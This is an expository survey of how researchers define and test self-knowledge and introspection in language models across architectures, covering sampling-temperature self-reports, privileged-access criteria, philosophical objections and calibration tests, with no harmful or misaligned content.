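# Behavioural definitions of self-knowledge in language models and their use across model architectures

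## What self-knowledge means for a language model, and the architectures in question

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible piece of text at a given position and uses those probabilities to generate text. Self-knowledge in such a model is true information that it has about itself and can show in its behaviour, such as that it lacks the answer to a question or that it tends to agree with its users. Researchers have looked for self-knowledge mostly in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all widely used chatbots. Fewer studies have examined models with other architectures.

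A chatbot may answer some questions and reply "I do not know the answer to this question" to others. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answers when a user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines when the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. The refusal could be self-knowledge, or it could be a phrase that training has attached to questions that look a certain way. Developers do train models to use such phrases. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on removing chosen knowledge from a finished model, lists twenty-five stock replies of this kind, including "That hasn't been included in my training data." That reply will usually be false for a topic that someone is trying to remove, because the model learned the topic from its training data.

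A model can refuse a question because it lacks the knowledge or because the question looks obscure, and it can use identical words in both cases. Suppose it has learned a great deal about a minor poet and nothing about a bestselling novelist. It will decline a question about the novelist if its refusals depend on what it knows, and a question about the poet if they depend on how obscure the question looks. In the second case, we learn nothing about the model from the refusal. Definitions of self-knowledge differ partly on whether a refusal that depends on knowledge must also be produced in a particular way inside the network.

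*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), summarised in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), provides some evidence about the internal computation that determines whether Claude answers a question or declines. Claude declines by default, but a familiar name activates an internal feature for known entities, which suppresses the default and lets the model answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features by hand while asking about Michael Batkin, a person unknown to the model, Claude asserted quite consistently that he plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other facts about the person. This is a rough and fallible form of self-knowledge, because refusal depends on how familiar the name is, which usually but not always matches whether the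 model has the answer.

### Four things a model could know about itself

Refusals concern the limits of a model's knowledge. A model might also have information about its identity, its behavioural tendencies or its current internal states, and each requires a different test.

Facts about identity include who made the model and what kind of network it is. Anyone can check such claims against public documents, but a correct claim is weak evidence that the model has inspected itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture. Researchers test whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge by scoring its answers and checking whether its refusals or stated confidence correlate with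 its errors.

Behavioural tendencies are patterns in what a model does across many prompts, such as the risks it takes, the options it prefers and the faults it repeats. Researchers can run the model many times and count how often each occurs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites models that had learned from examples of insecure computer code and could then state that they write insecure code, although nobody had trained them to say so. Present internal states, such as which concept is active in the network or how it is working out a sum, are the hardest of the four to check. An outsider has to look inside the network, or alter something there, to find out whether a report about them is true.

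Self-knowledge is distinct from introspection, self-awareness and consciousness. Introspection is a way of getting self-knowledge from one's own internal states rather than from evidence that others could use equally well. A model that rereads its own odd replies and concludes that a user has manipulated it has learned something about itself without introspecting. Self-awareness is a broader and looser term for a system's ongoing understanding of itself as a distinct thing in a situation. Consciousness concerns whether a system has any experience at all, and a system could have accurate information about itself without being conscious.

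### Why researchers turned to behaviour

It is hard to learn what a language model knows about itself by asking it. Language models learn to continue human writing, in which people constantly describe what they feel, remember and doubt, so they will talk fluently about an inner life whether or not what they say is accurate. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) attributes to the philosopher Robert Long the working assumption that current self-reports are unreliable because training rewards models for reproducing text faithfully, not for making true statements about themselves.

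In Anthropic's study, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel computations, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the standard school method of adding the columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without a method to copy.

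People make a similar mistake when they explain their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name a detergent, among other things. The word pairs doubled the rate of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%, but students said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it.

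Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what, and are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Their best evidence is that observers who only read a description of an experiment made predictions that closely resembled the participants' explanations. This is hard to explain if participants were consulting something only they could see. Nisbett and Wilson list several limits of the studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The results also don't rule out that people could sometimes report accurately, for example if someone interrupted them in the middle of the process. Despite these limits, the same comparison can be made for language models, with another model as the observer.

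Animal researchers had the opposite difficulty, since their subjects give no verbal reports. They study metacognition, an individual's awareness of its own knowledge and its ability to act on it. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) describes their most common method, the opt-out test, in which an animal can attempt a hard task for a large reward or decline it for a smaller, certain one. Researchers infer metacognition if the animal declines mainly on hard trials and also does worse on trials it must attempt than on trials it chooses to attempt. The second condition matters because an animal that declined at random would do equally well on both kinds of trial.

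Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, applied the method to memory. Monkeys saw an image and, on some trials, could then choose whether to take a test on it. They were correct more often on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* extends the result to memory for order. Monkeys judged the order of two images best when many other images had appeared between them, and declined the test more often when few had. Studies of dolphins, rats and honeybees have found similar results.

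The main objection is that the animals may have learned a habit. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, acknowledge that after long training on one kind of test, a monkey could learn which trials go badly and decline those without any sense of its own memory. The same objection applies to a language model that may only have learned a phrase. Templer and Hampton therefore tested whether the declining carried over to new kinds of test, and they report that it did. Watson's computer simulation of evolution suggests another problem. When a task was about equally hard every time, the simulated individuals did well with a fixed inclination to accept or decline, and metacognition's benefits did not outweigh its disadvantages. A test made only of very hard questions would likewise fail to distinguish a model that recognises its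 ignorance from one that always declines.

Researchers still dispute how much such behaviour implies about consciousness, as *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports for animals. Some theorists allow for implicit metacognition without conscious representation. The opt-out test appeals to people who study machines largely because they can use it without resolving this dispute.

### Weights, activations, fine-tuning and probes

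Training sets a model's weights, often billions of numbers, which stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the text it is given, so they change with each new text. For example, the weights store what a model has learned about basketball, but only the activations show that it is currently processing the name Michael Jordan.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights again. Developers use it to turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model that answers questions and sometimes declines to answer them.

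A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from activations. To build one for the running example, they would record the activations at the last word of many names, label each name by whether the model gets facts about that person right, and fit the classifier to the labels. If the probe sorts new names correctly, the information is present in the network. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, and the evidence on whether it does has recently shifted.

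In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool related to the probe that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. One direction was active mainly on known names, such as "12 Angry Men", and another mainly on unknown ones, such as the invented "20 Angry Men". Adding the unknown-name direction to the activations of the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions. Because the directions came from the base model, the team concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing mechanism. They call this possible self-knowledge, but warn that a model with it may lack other forms.

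Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering and also got a strong effect: refusals and other admissions of ignorance rose from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. But the added vector was about twice as long as the one already there. When they set the feature at the name's last token to a high value that occurs in ordinary text, the rate changed by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Copying the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known ones reproduced only 0.12 of the natural difference in refusals, with an interval that also included zero. They also tested a broader direction, the average difference between the two groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing it reproduced 0.89 of the difference, but removing it eliminated only 0.07. The network does distinguish names it recognises from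 those it doesn't, but the published feature seems to reflect that recognition more than it causes the refusal.

### How information reaches the output in each architecture

The sentence "Michael Jordan plays basketball" can illustrate every architecture. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each word is one token and that the task is to supply "basketball" after the other three.

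A transformer keeps a vector for each position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The layers exchange information between positions by attention. At "plays", a layer computes a query vector q, and it compares the query with a key vector k at every position so far. Each position also offers a value vector v. The layer weights position i by

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

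and adds the weighted sum Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, after a further learned transformation, to the vector at "plays". The last layer turns that vector into a probability for every possible next token. In Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues found that early attention operations merge a name into its last token, here "Jordan", and that later ones pick out facts about the person and carry them to the final position. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in an attention cache, so "Michael" stays available for consultation however long the text grows.

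A recurrent model has no such store. It reads one token at a time and folds each into a memory of fixed size, the recurrent state. In the long short-term memory network, a classic design, the update is cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ, where c is the memory, c̃ is the new content, and f and i are gates between 0 and 1 that control how much of each entry is kept and how much new content is added. When the model reaches "plays", the only information about "Michael Jordan" it can use to predict "basketball" is what remains in the memory. *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) presents a recurrent language model with up to 14 billion parameters whose memory amounts to a fading average. At "plays", the value from "Jordan" has not decayed, while the value from "Michael" has been multiplied by e⁻ʷ, where w is a decay rate learned separately for each entry.

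State-space models are recurrent models whose update is linear in the state. *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) writes them as hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ, with output yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dₜuₜ, where u is the incoming token's vector and h is the state. Attention can be written in the same form, but only with an infinitely large state. In Mamba, the best-known state-space model, the current token sets a step size. A large step fades the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a step near zero leaves the state almost unchanged, so the model can keep "Jordan" in its state through a run of filler words.

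A looped transformer, such as Ouro or Huginn, uses attention and processes text from left to right like an ordinary transformer, but it passes each token through the same layers several times. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", each pass updates the vector at "plays" by attending again to "Michael" and "Jordan". Researchers can decode a provisional prediction after each pass and track how the probability of "basketball" changes before the model outputs a word.

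Masked language models, of which BERT is the best known, predict hidden words using the context on both sides. In "Michael ___ plays basketball", for example, the word "basketball" helps the model identify the missing word, "Jordan". To match the other examples, one would hide "basketball" instead. (Engineers also use "masked" to describe left-to-right attention, which hides later tokens.) Masked language models have no built-in procedure for writing a reply, so an experimenter who wants one to produce "I do not know" must decide in advance where to put the blanks.

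A diffusion language model writes by filling in blanks. In a common version, every position in the reply starts blank. The model predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions it gives the highest probability, and repeats the process on the remaining blanks. The model can therefore fill in later words before earlier ones. In "Michael Jordan plays basketball", it might settle "basketball" and "Michael" in one step, then "Jordan", then "plays". In "I do not know", it might settle "know" before "I". Some versions can also change words already filled in. Between steps, the simplest designs keep only the partly finished text and recompute the activations.

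## Definitions of self-knowledge that rest on behaviour

Under a behavioural definition, whether a model has self-knowledge is determined by its outputs under stated conditions. Such a definition does not refer to attention caches or recurrent states, so it might in principle cover every architecture. Researchers have proposed several, mostly as definitions of introspection, but they disagree about what a model must do beyond answering correctly. The strictest definitions are not purely behavioural, because outputs alone could not show that a model meets them.

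One case separates the definitions well: a user asks a model whether its own sampling temperature is high or low. A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score z. Software then converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token at random, using

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the sampling temperature. Suppose that only two tokens have a real chance and that one scores 2 points more than the other. At T = 0.5 the software picks the higher-scoring token 98% of the time, and at T = 1.5 it does so 79% of the time. Low temperatures therefore give predictable text, and high ones give varied and sometimes incoherent text.

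Whoever runs the model chooses the sampling temperature when running it, so the model cannot have memorised it in training. People have no sampling temperature, so the model can't report it by imitating how people describe themselves either. The temperature acts only after the network has computed its scores, so it affects the network's activations indirectly, through the tokens it helps select.

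### From correct reports to causal links

The weakest definition requires only that a self-report be true. If s is the real setting and r is the model's report, a researcher measures the share of N trials on which the two agree:

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[rᵢ = sᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Outputs are enough to settle this, provided that the researcher knows the setting.

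In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model, about its sampling temperature. The model usually replied that it had no temperature, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body temperature. They then told it that it was a language model with a temperature setting. At T = 0.5 it correctly estimated a low temperature and cited the consistency of its recent responses, but the exchange contained no earlier responses. A model that always answered "low" would also have been correct at this setting. At T = 1.5 the same prompt produced a rambling reply with no estimate.

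Comparing the model with an outsider controls for lucky guesses of this kind. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe a criterion from Felix Binder and colleagues, under which a model M₁ introspects if it predicts properties of its own outputs better than another model M₂ can from the same prompt:

accuracy(M₁ predicting M₁) > accuracy(M₂ predicting M₁)

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model, M₂, to predict another model, M₁, from records of M₁'s behaviour, but M₁ still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than M₂ did.

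Applying the criterion requires only the two models' outputs, which don't show how M₁ succeeded. To predict whether its reply to a question would start with a vowel, a model could work out the reply internally and check the first letter. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that such self-simulation could explain their result. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li sets a stricter comparison, in which M₂ gets the same training and computing resources as M₁, along with M₁'s inputs and outputs. M₂ could then run the same simulation, so M₁ would gain no advantage from it.

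Li also wants a causal connection between what a model says about itself and what it does. Suppose a diagnostic model tends to diagnose whatever illness the user suggests. It should report this tendency, and stop reporting it once training removes it. Conversely, training the model to say that it ignores users' suggestions should make it ignore them more. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the results on whether current models have privileged access as mixed, and *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that researchers often treat privileged access as a prerequisite of introspection while still debating whether models have it.

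Comsa and Shanahan do not require any advantage over outsiders. On their "lightweight" account, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. For temperature, the causal half implies that changing the setting should change the answers:

P("high" | T set to 1.5) > P("high" | T set to 0.5)

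Comsa and Shanahan obtained correct reports by having Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge its own sampling temperature from that sentence. At T = 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At T = 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", remarked on the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the model reasoned from the sentence to its report. They did not measure how often Gemini was right, but they say it was sometimes wrong.

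Comsa and Shanahan reject another example because it lacks such a link. After writing a short poem, Gemini Pro 1.5 described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They think it much more plausible that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work.

A definition like theirs needs to specify which causal processes count. The online essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes that it is easy to invent deviant ones that shouldn't. For example, suppose a model is asked whether its sampling temperature is LOW or HIGH, and it scores LOW 2 points above HIGH whatever it has just written. Under the sampling formula, it will answer LOW 98% of the time at T = 0.5 and HIGH 21% of the time at T = 1.5. Over equal numbers of trials at the two settings, it will be right about 60% of the time. The temperature causes the difference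 in its answers, but the model has not assessed anything.

Anyone running a model can change its temperature, so a researcher can show from outputs that the model's reports depend on that setting. Outputs alone won't show how the setting affects the reports. A researcher would usually have to alter the network's activations even to show that a report depends on an internal state, such as an active concept.

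### Use in behaviour, and advantage at equal cost

The lightweight account grew partly out of a philosophical proposal about minds in general. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) count a process as introspection if it represents the system's own current mental states and the system can use the resulting information for "online behavioural control", meaning control over what the system is doing now. For example, a person who notices a strong urge to start an argument and leaves the room has used introspective information in this way.

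The definition is broad. "Current" states include long-term memories and standing beliefs as well as passing moods. The information must be available to guide behaviour but need not actually guide it. The system must represent states that are in fact mental, but it need not represent them as mental. Kammerer and Frankish, however, exclude a scientist who forms beliefs about their own mind from brain scans or behavioural data, because with present technology this would not usually yield information that could be used for online control of behaviour.

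Temperature fits this definition awkwardly. Kammerer and Frankish allow for artificial analogues of beliefs and emotions, but a setting in the sampling software is hardly such an analogue. Comsa and Shanahan avoid this problem by replacing "mental states" with "internal states", which also keeps their definition from implying consciousness. The control condition is easier to meet, because a model that has written LOW can take that word into account in what it writes next.

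Experimenters could test for control by telling a model to answer the next question in one word if its temperature is high and in a full sentence if it is low. *Introspection in LLMs* argues for tests of this kind, in which a model uses an arbitrary action to show what it has introspected, as animals do in metacognition experiments. Training data probably contains few sentences in which speakers say they have no access to their own internal states, so a model that lacked introspection would be unlikely to say so. An arbitrary action is harder to copy from human writing than a claim about one's internal states.

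*Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), a reply to Kammerer and Frankish, calls for measures that separate introspection from response biases and from first-order processes, which deal with the task rather than the system's own states. Outputs can expose a response bias, such as a standing preference for the word LOW. They show less reliably that a model represents its state rather than just reacting to some sign of it. The monkey studies faced the same difficulty.

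In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think the lightweight account leaves out the main reason for wanting introspective models. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, and a causal chain connects the fever to the report, but intuitively this isn't introspection. If a model learns about itself only by a method anyone could apply, developers could get the same information from an external evaluator.

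Their own definition counts a process as introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process of equal or lower computational cost that is open to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. If p is the model's process, the condition is

reliability(p) > reliability(q) for every third-party process q with cost(q) ≤ cost(p)

The definition counts the amount of computation, so a model doesn't qualify merely because the outsider's hardware is slower. The process can make mistakes and still qualify. Song and colleagues would also be willing to rule out very low-level states, since a shortcut for reading the value of one neuron doesn't seem like introspection.

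A model could in principle meet this condition for temperature. It computes a score for every token, so it could detect when the text contains many tokens it had scored low, which would suggest a high temperature. An outside model with different weights would have to estimate those scores. Song and colleagues tested whether models have this advantage in practice.

The experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Google no longer offered the earlier Gemini models through its API. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) and then judged whether its own temperature was HIGH or LOW. Each prompt was run three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which produced 567 sentences per model. Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a request for a crazy sentence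 and LOW after a request for a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models' answers followed the style and subject of the sentence, which the prompt largely determined.

In their second study, Song and colleagues used the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They gave each sentence, with a description of its prompt, to all four models and asked whether the temperature had been high or low. Neither the original self-reports nor the judgements of other models' sentences were more accurate than chance, and the self-reports were no more accurate than those judgements. The models therefore showed no privileged access under this definition, and no advantage of the kind Binder and colleagues look for.

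When both the model and the outsider perform at chance, the model may lack privileged access, or there may have been little to detect. The comparison can't distinguish these cases, which weakens it as evidence against privileged access. Comsa and Shanahan had chosen Gemini Pro 1.0 because its writing varied more with temperature than that of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the later models' writing may also vary less. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that the elephant reports reflect a dependable ability, because if a model is right only as often as chance, nobody can tell which of its correct reports came through the causal chain that Comsa and Shanahan describe and which were luck.

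Under Song and colleagues' definition, outputs can refute a claim to introspection but can't fully confirm it. The claim fails if even one third party does as well with the same amount of computation, but nobody can try every possible process. The answer also depends on what the third party is allowed to do. Singh and colleagues give the example of models that had learned how much weight to put on features such as price when choosing a flat. A third party who sees only one conversation can't work out those weights, but one who can make the model choose thousands of times can estimate them well.

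### Requirements on what happens inside the model

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions for introspective awareness, which *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* summarises. The model's statement about itself must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that the state it describes helps to cause it. The link between the state and the statement must be internal to the model. Finally, the mechanism must include an internal representation of the model's own state, a condition Lindsey calls metacognitive representation.

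The elephant reports can satisfy accuracy and grounding, but they fail on internality because the temperature's influence leaves the network as text and returns as input. A model that tracked how improbable its own tokens had been, without inferring this from the text, would come closer to meeting the internality condition. Researchers can get some evidence about internality from outputs by replacing the model's sentence with someone else's and checking whether the report follows the new text, but they have to examine the model's internals to find a representation of its own state.

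Singh and colleagues combine privileged access with second-order representation. For privileged access, a report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. In ordinary use, however, anyone with the weights could recompute every activation from the input, so the condition makes sense only relative to observers without the weights, such as the simple classifiers that Singh and colleagues train on the input. An experimenter who injects a concept changes the activations without changing the input, so nobody could learn of the injection from the input.

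Singh and colleagues require more for introspection than privileged access. The model must also have an internal state that represents another of its internal states, for example as abnormal or as a guess. They add this requirement because a language model uses its internal states for everything it does. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its activations to do so, but nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the requirement to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, as well as use the values themselves.

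Accurate reports can't establish that a model monitors itself. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector is longer than some threshold. This rule could detect interventions reliably, and its outputs could be identical to those of a system that does monitor itself. A model that answers HIGH through sampling noise alone raises a similar problem for comparisons between a model's reports about itself and an outside model's guesses. If the outside model can only guess from the text, it will be right half the time, so a 60% success rate for the first model looks like an advantage even though that model represents nothing about itself.

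Singh and colleagues offer no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another, but they describe evidence that would help. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to several relevant kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the network should use it, perhaps to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate it from the cue that usually triggers it. Song and colleagues' crazy sentences do this by separating strange text from high temperature, and the reports follow the strange text.

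The distinction may not always exist. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* observes that one representation may stand for both a red apple and a creature's own experience of red, in which case there is no clear fact about which of the two the creature is responding to. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the researchers they criticise define introspection functionally and never claimed the stronger kind. They object that terms such as "introspective awareness" invite readers to assume the stronger kind.

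A model that explains its own activations already works in its own internal format, while another model must first learn to translate. Li sees this as a source of privileged access and a reason to train models to explain themselves, but Singh and colleagues see any resulting advantage as a consequence of the architecture that doesn't imply a distinct introspective process.

| Definition | Can outputs settle it? | Temperature reports |
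|---|---|---|
| Accurate self-report | Yes, if the true setting is known | Correct in some of Gemini's replies; at chance in four later models |
| Better self-prediction than an outsider (Binder and colleagues) | Yes, using outputs from both models | No advantage found |
| Causal link to the state (Comsa and Shanahan) | Partly: they can show dependence if experimenters can set the state from outside | Met in the elephant examples, on their reading |
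| Self-representation available for control (Kammerer and Frankish) | Partly: they can show use but not representation | Doubtful, since temperature is hardly a mental state |
| Advantage over any equally cheap outside process (Song and colleagues) | They can refute it but not fully confirm it | Not met |
| Accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation (Lindsey) | No | Not met, because the link runs through the text |
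| Privileged access and second-order representation (Singh and colleagues) | No | Not met, because the text supplies the cues |

The definitions are ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest. The elephant reports satisfy Comsa and Shanahan's causal condition but show no sign of the advantage that Binder and colleagues require. A self-simulating model could have that advantage without meeting Lindsey's last condition.

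### The inferential view of self-knowledge

Comsa and Shanahan's willingness to count the elephant reports makes more sense given the inferential view of human self-knowledge, a long-standing view that the philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Alison Gopnik have defended in different forms. On this view, people learn what they think and feel largely the way they learn what others think and feel, by applying a rough theory of how minds work. Many traditional accounts hold instead that people know their own minds immediately and by a route that nobody else has. Nisbett and Wilson's findings fit the inferential view, since their participants explained themselves much as outside observers did.

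Comsa and Shanahan list some forms the process could take, such as rationalising one's recent conduct, simulating what one is likely to do next, or talking to oneself about the situation. They claim that if a respectable theory of human introspection allows inference from one's own behaviour, then a model's use of inference doesn't disqualify it. They take no position on whether human introspection works this way.

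They suggest that a model could also learn how uncertain it is by generating several answers to a question and checking how much they agree. It could do this in hidden reasoning before giving the user a single confidence rating. The rating would meet the lightweight definition, because the model's uncertainty would cause the disagreement among the answers and that disagreement would cause the rating. It would fail Song and colleagues' definition, because anyone else could sample the same number of answers from the model and compare them with the same amount of computation.

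The inferential view thus weakens the complaint that a model is "only" drawing inferences, but it doesn't show that the model has any advantage over an observer. People who interpret themselves still have evidence that others lack, such as silent speech and memories of what they did when alone. A model that judges its temperature from a printed sentence has the same evidence as any reader. Hidden reasoning would give the model evidence that is closer to private, but a developer who read the log would have it too.

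Singh and colleagues accept that the inferential view is a legitimate account of introspection. They set it aside because it is easier to satisfy and because they think it isn't what motivates claims that models have introspective awareness. Kammerer and Frankish count inferential self-knowledge as introspection if its results can guide current behaviour.

### Objections to the lightweight account

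Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, uses the term "lightweight account" for both Comsa and Shanahan's definition and Kammerer and Frankish's. She argues that language models lack a persistent subject that could introspect. Introspection takes time, so whoever has the mental state must still be there to report it. Each step of a chatbot conversation is a separate processing event, possibly on a different machine, and she argues that only the stored text connects them. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a person persists through causal connections between psychological states, such as memories and lasting desires. Zakharova doubts that rereading a transcript could provide such connections. Fluent first-person talk does not show that a model introspects, since a novelist can write a convincing diary for a character without the character introspecting.

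Comsa and Shanahan anticipate part of this, noting that any model could receive the record of another model's conversation and continue it as if it had been there all along. They therefore had Gemini write its sentence and its report within a single response, which they treat as one operation by one entity. They add that human memory is also prone to error and influenced by social context. Kammerer and Frankish consider the related argument that genuine mental states require a subject who can think "these are my thoughts". They reply that this would settle only how to use the word "mental", and that researchers could coin another term for states that work the same way and study how systems represent those.

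Zakharova concedes that a subject might exist for a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. The elephant reports take dozens of passes, so her objection still applies to them. But her objection is about whether anyone is introspecting, and a report can be true of a system whether or not anyone is. A developer who wants to know the temperature can use a correct report without settling whether a subject persists. The developer does need to specify which run of the model the report is about, because two conversations that use the same weights can have different temperatures.

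Zakharova's next objection concerns mistakes about whose state it is. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that a person who feels hungry in the usual way can't wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" That question does make sense for a model judging a sentence, because the sentence would support the same conclusion if another model had written it. Zakharova compares this to a person who rereads their own muddled paragraph about elephants and concludes that the writer must have been anxious. Even if anxiety did cause the muddle, the person is interpreting a text. She suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than that of other models, a comparison that Song and colleagues made.

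Philosophers disagree about whether human introspection is always immune to this mistake and, if so, why. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that they deliberately left first-person authority out of their definition, to avoid building human peculiarities into a concept meant for other minds. That reply defends their definition but doesn't solve the practical problem. If an experimenter inserted a high-temperature sentence into the reply of a model running at low temperature, the model would probably answer HIGH and be wrong about its own temperature.

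*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* raises the possibility that self-reports understate a model's self-knowledge. In the text that models learn from, "I" almost always refers to a human author. A model can continue an online discussion in which someone describes their mental imagery without using any information about its own states. It might therefore have accurate internal information about itself that is never connected to the "I" in its output.

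Zakharova's last objection is that any self-regulating device would count as introspective under the account. She describes a heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, exchange readings, adjust the temperature and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors itself, controls its behaviour and communicates its states, but nobody thinks it introspects. The human body also regulates sweating and immune responses without introspection. In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Stoljar likewise finds Kammerer and Frankish's definition too general. He thinks a narrower definition is possible but would lead to a different kind of research programme from the one they have in mind.

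Kammerer and Frankish can partly answer these examples. They assume that introspective information is accessible throughout the system and usually feeds into its reasoning, which would exclude sweating and immune responses. They can also reply that a thermostat has no mental states to represent. Zakharova answers that Kammerer and Frankish don't require a system to represent its states as mental, so an introspecting system and a thermostat could use the same mechanism. She adds that if the heating system's readings happened to correlate closely with a person's moods, the person could "introspect" by checking the display. Kammerer and Frankish's reason for excluding the scientist with a brain scanner is similarly vulnerable because it depends on present technology, and a scientist with a fast enough scanner would qualify.

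This objection is a bigger problem for Comsa and Shanahan's definition. Because they replace "mental states" with "internal states", they cannot exclude the thermostat on the grounds that it has no mind. Their definition applies only to language models, but when a heating system displays "boiler on" because its boiler is on, the display has the same causal structure as Gemini's report that its sampling temperature is low.

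## Tests of whether a model knows what it knows

Anyone who relies on a chatbot has reason to care whether it can tell which questions it will get right. Researchers can test this more directly than knowledge of sampling temperature, because they can mark the answers. Most of their evidence comes from left-to-right transformers, although a few teams have run confidence experiments on masked, diffusion and looped models. Some benchmark suites also include questions about the limits of a model's knowledge.

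### Three designs

A researcher can ask a model how confident it is and compare the reply with its accuracy. The model answers a question and gives a probability that the answer is correct. After many questions, the researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between accuracy and confidence over B groups of equal size:

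ECE = (1/B) Σ_b |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

"Confidence" can mean a number the model writes or the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. These are different measures, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models are mostly overconfident when they have to put their confidence into words.

A researcher can instead show the model a question and ask it to predict, without answering, whether it knows the answer. The researcher then asks the question in a separate conversation and marks the reply. Because the conversations are separate, the model can't base its prediction on an answer it has already written, or adjust its answer to fit the prediction.

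Researchers can also test self-knowledge without asking about confidence. They let the model answer or decline for a reward, as Hampton did with monkeys, and judge its self-knowledge by how well it chooses. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it should answer when p is above 0.5. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, the threshold would be 0.75.

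### Scoring the model's judgement

Suppose that a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. In separate conversations, it says whether it knows each answer, with these results:

| | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I know" | 50 | 20 |
| Says "I don't know" | 10 | 20 |

The model outputs "I know" for 50 of the 60 questions it answers correctly, a hit rate of 0.83, and for 20 of the 40 it answers wrongly, a false-alarm rate of 0.50. Of the 70 questions for which it outputs "I know", it answers 50 correctly, or 71%, compared with 60% of all questions.

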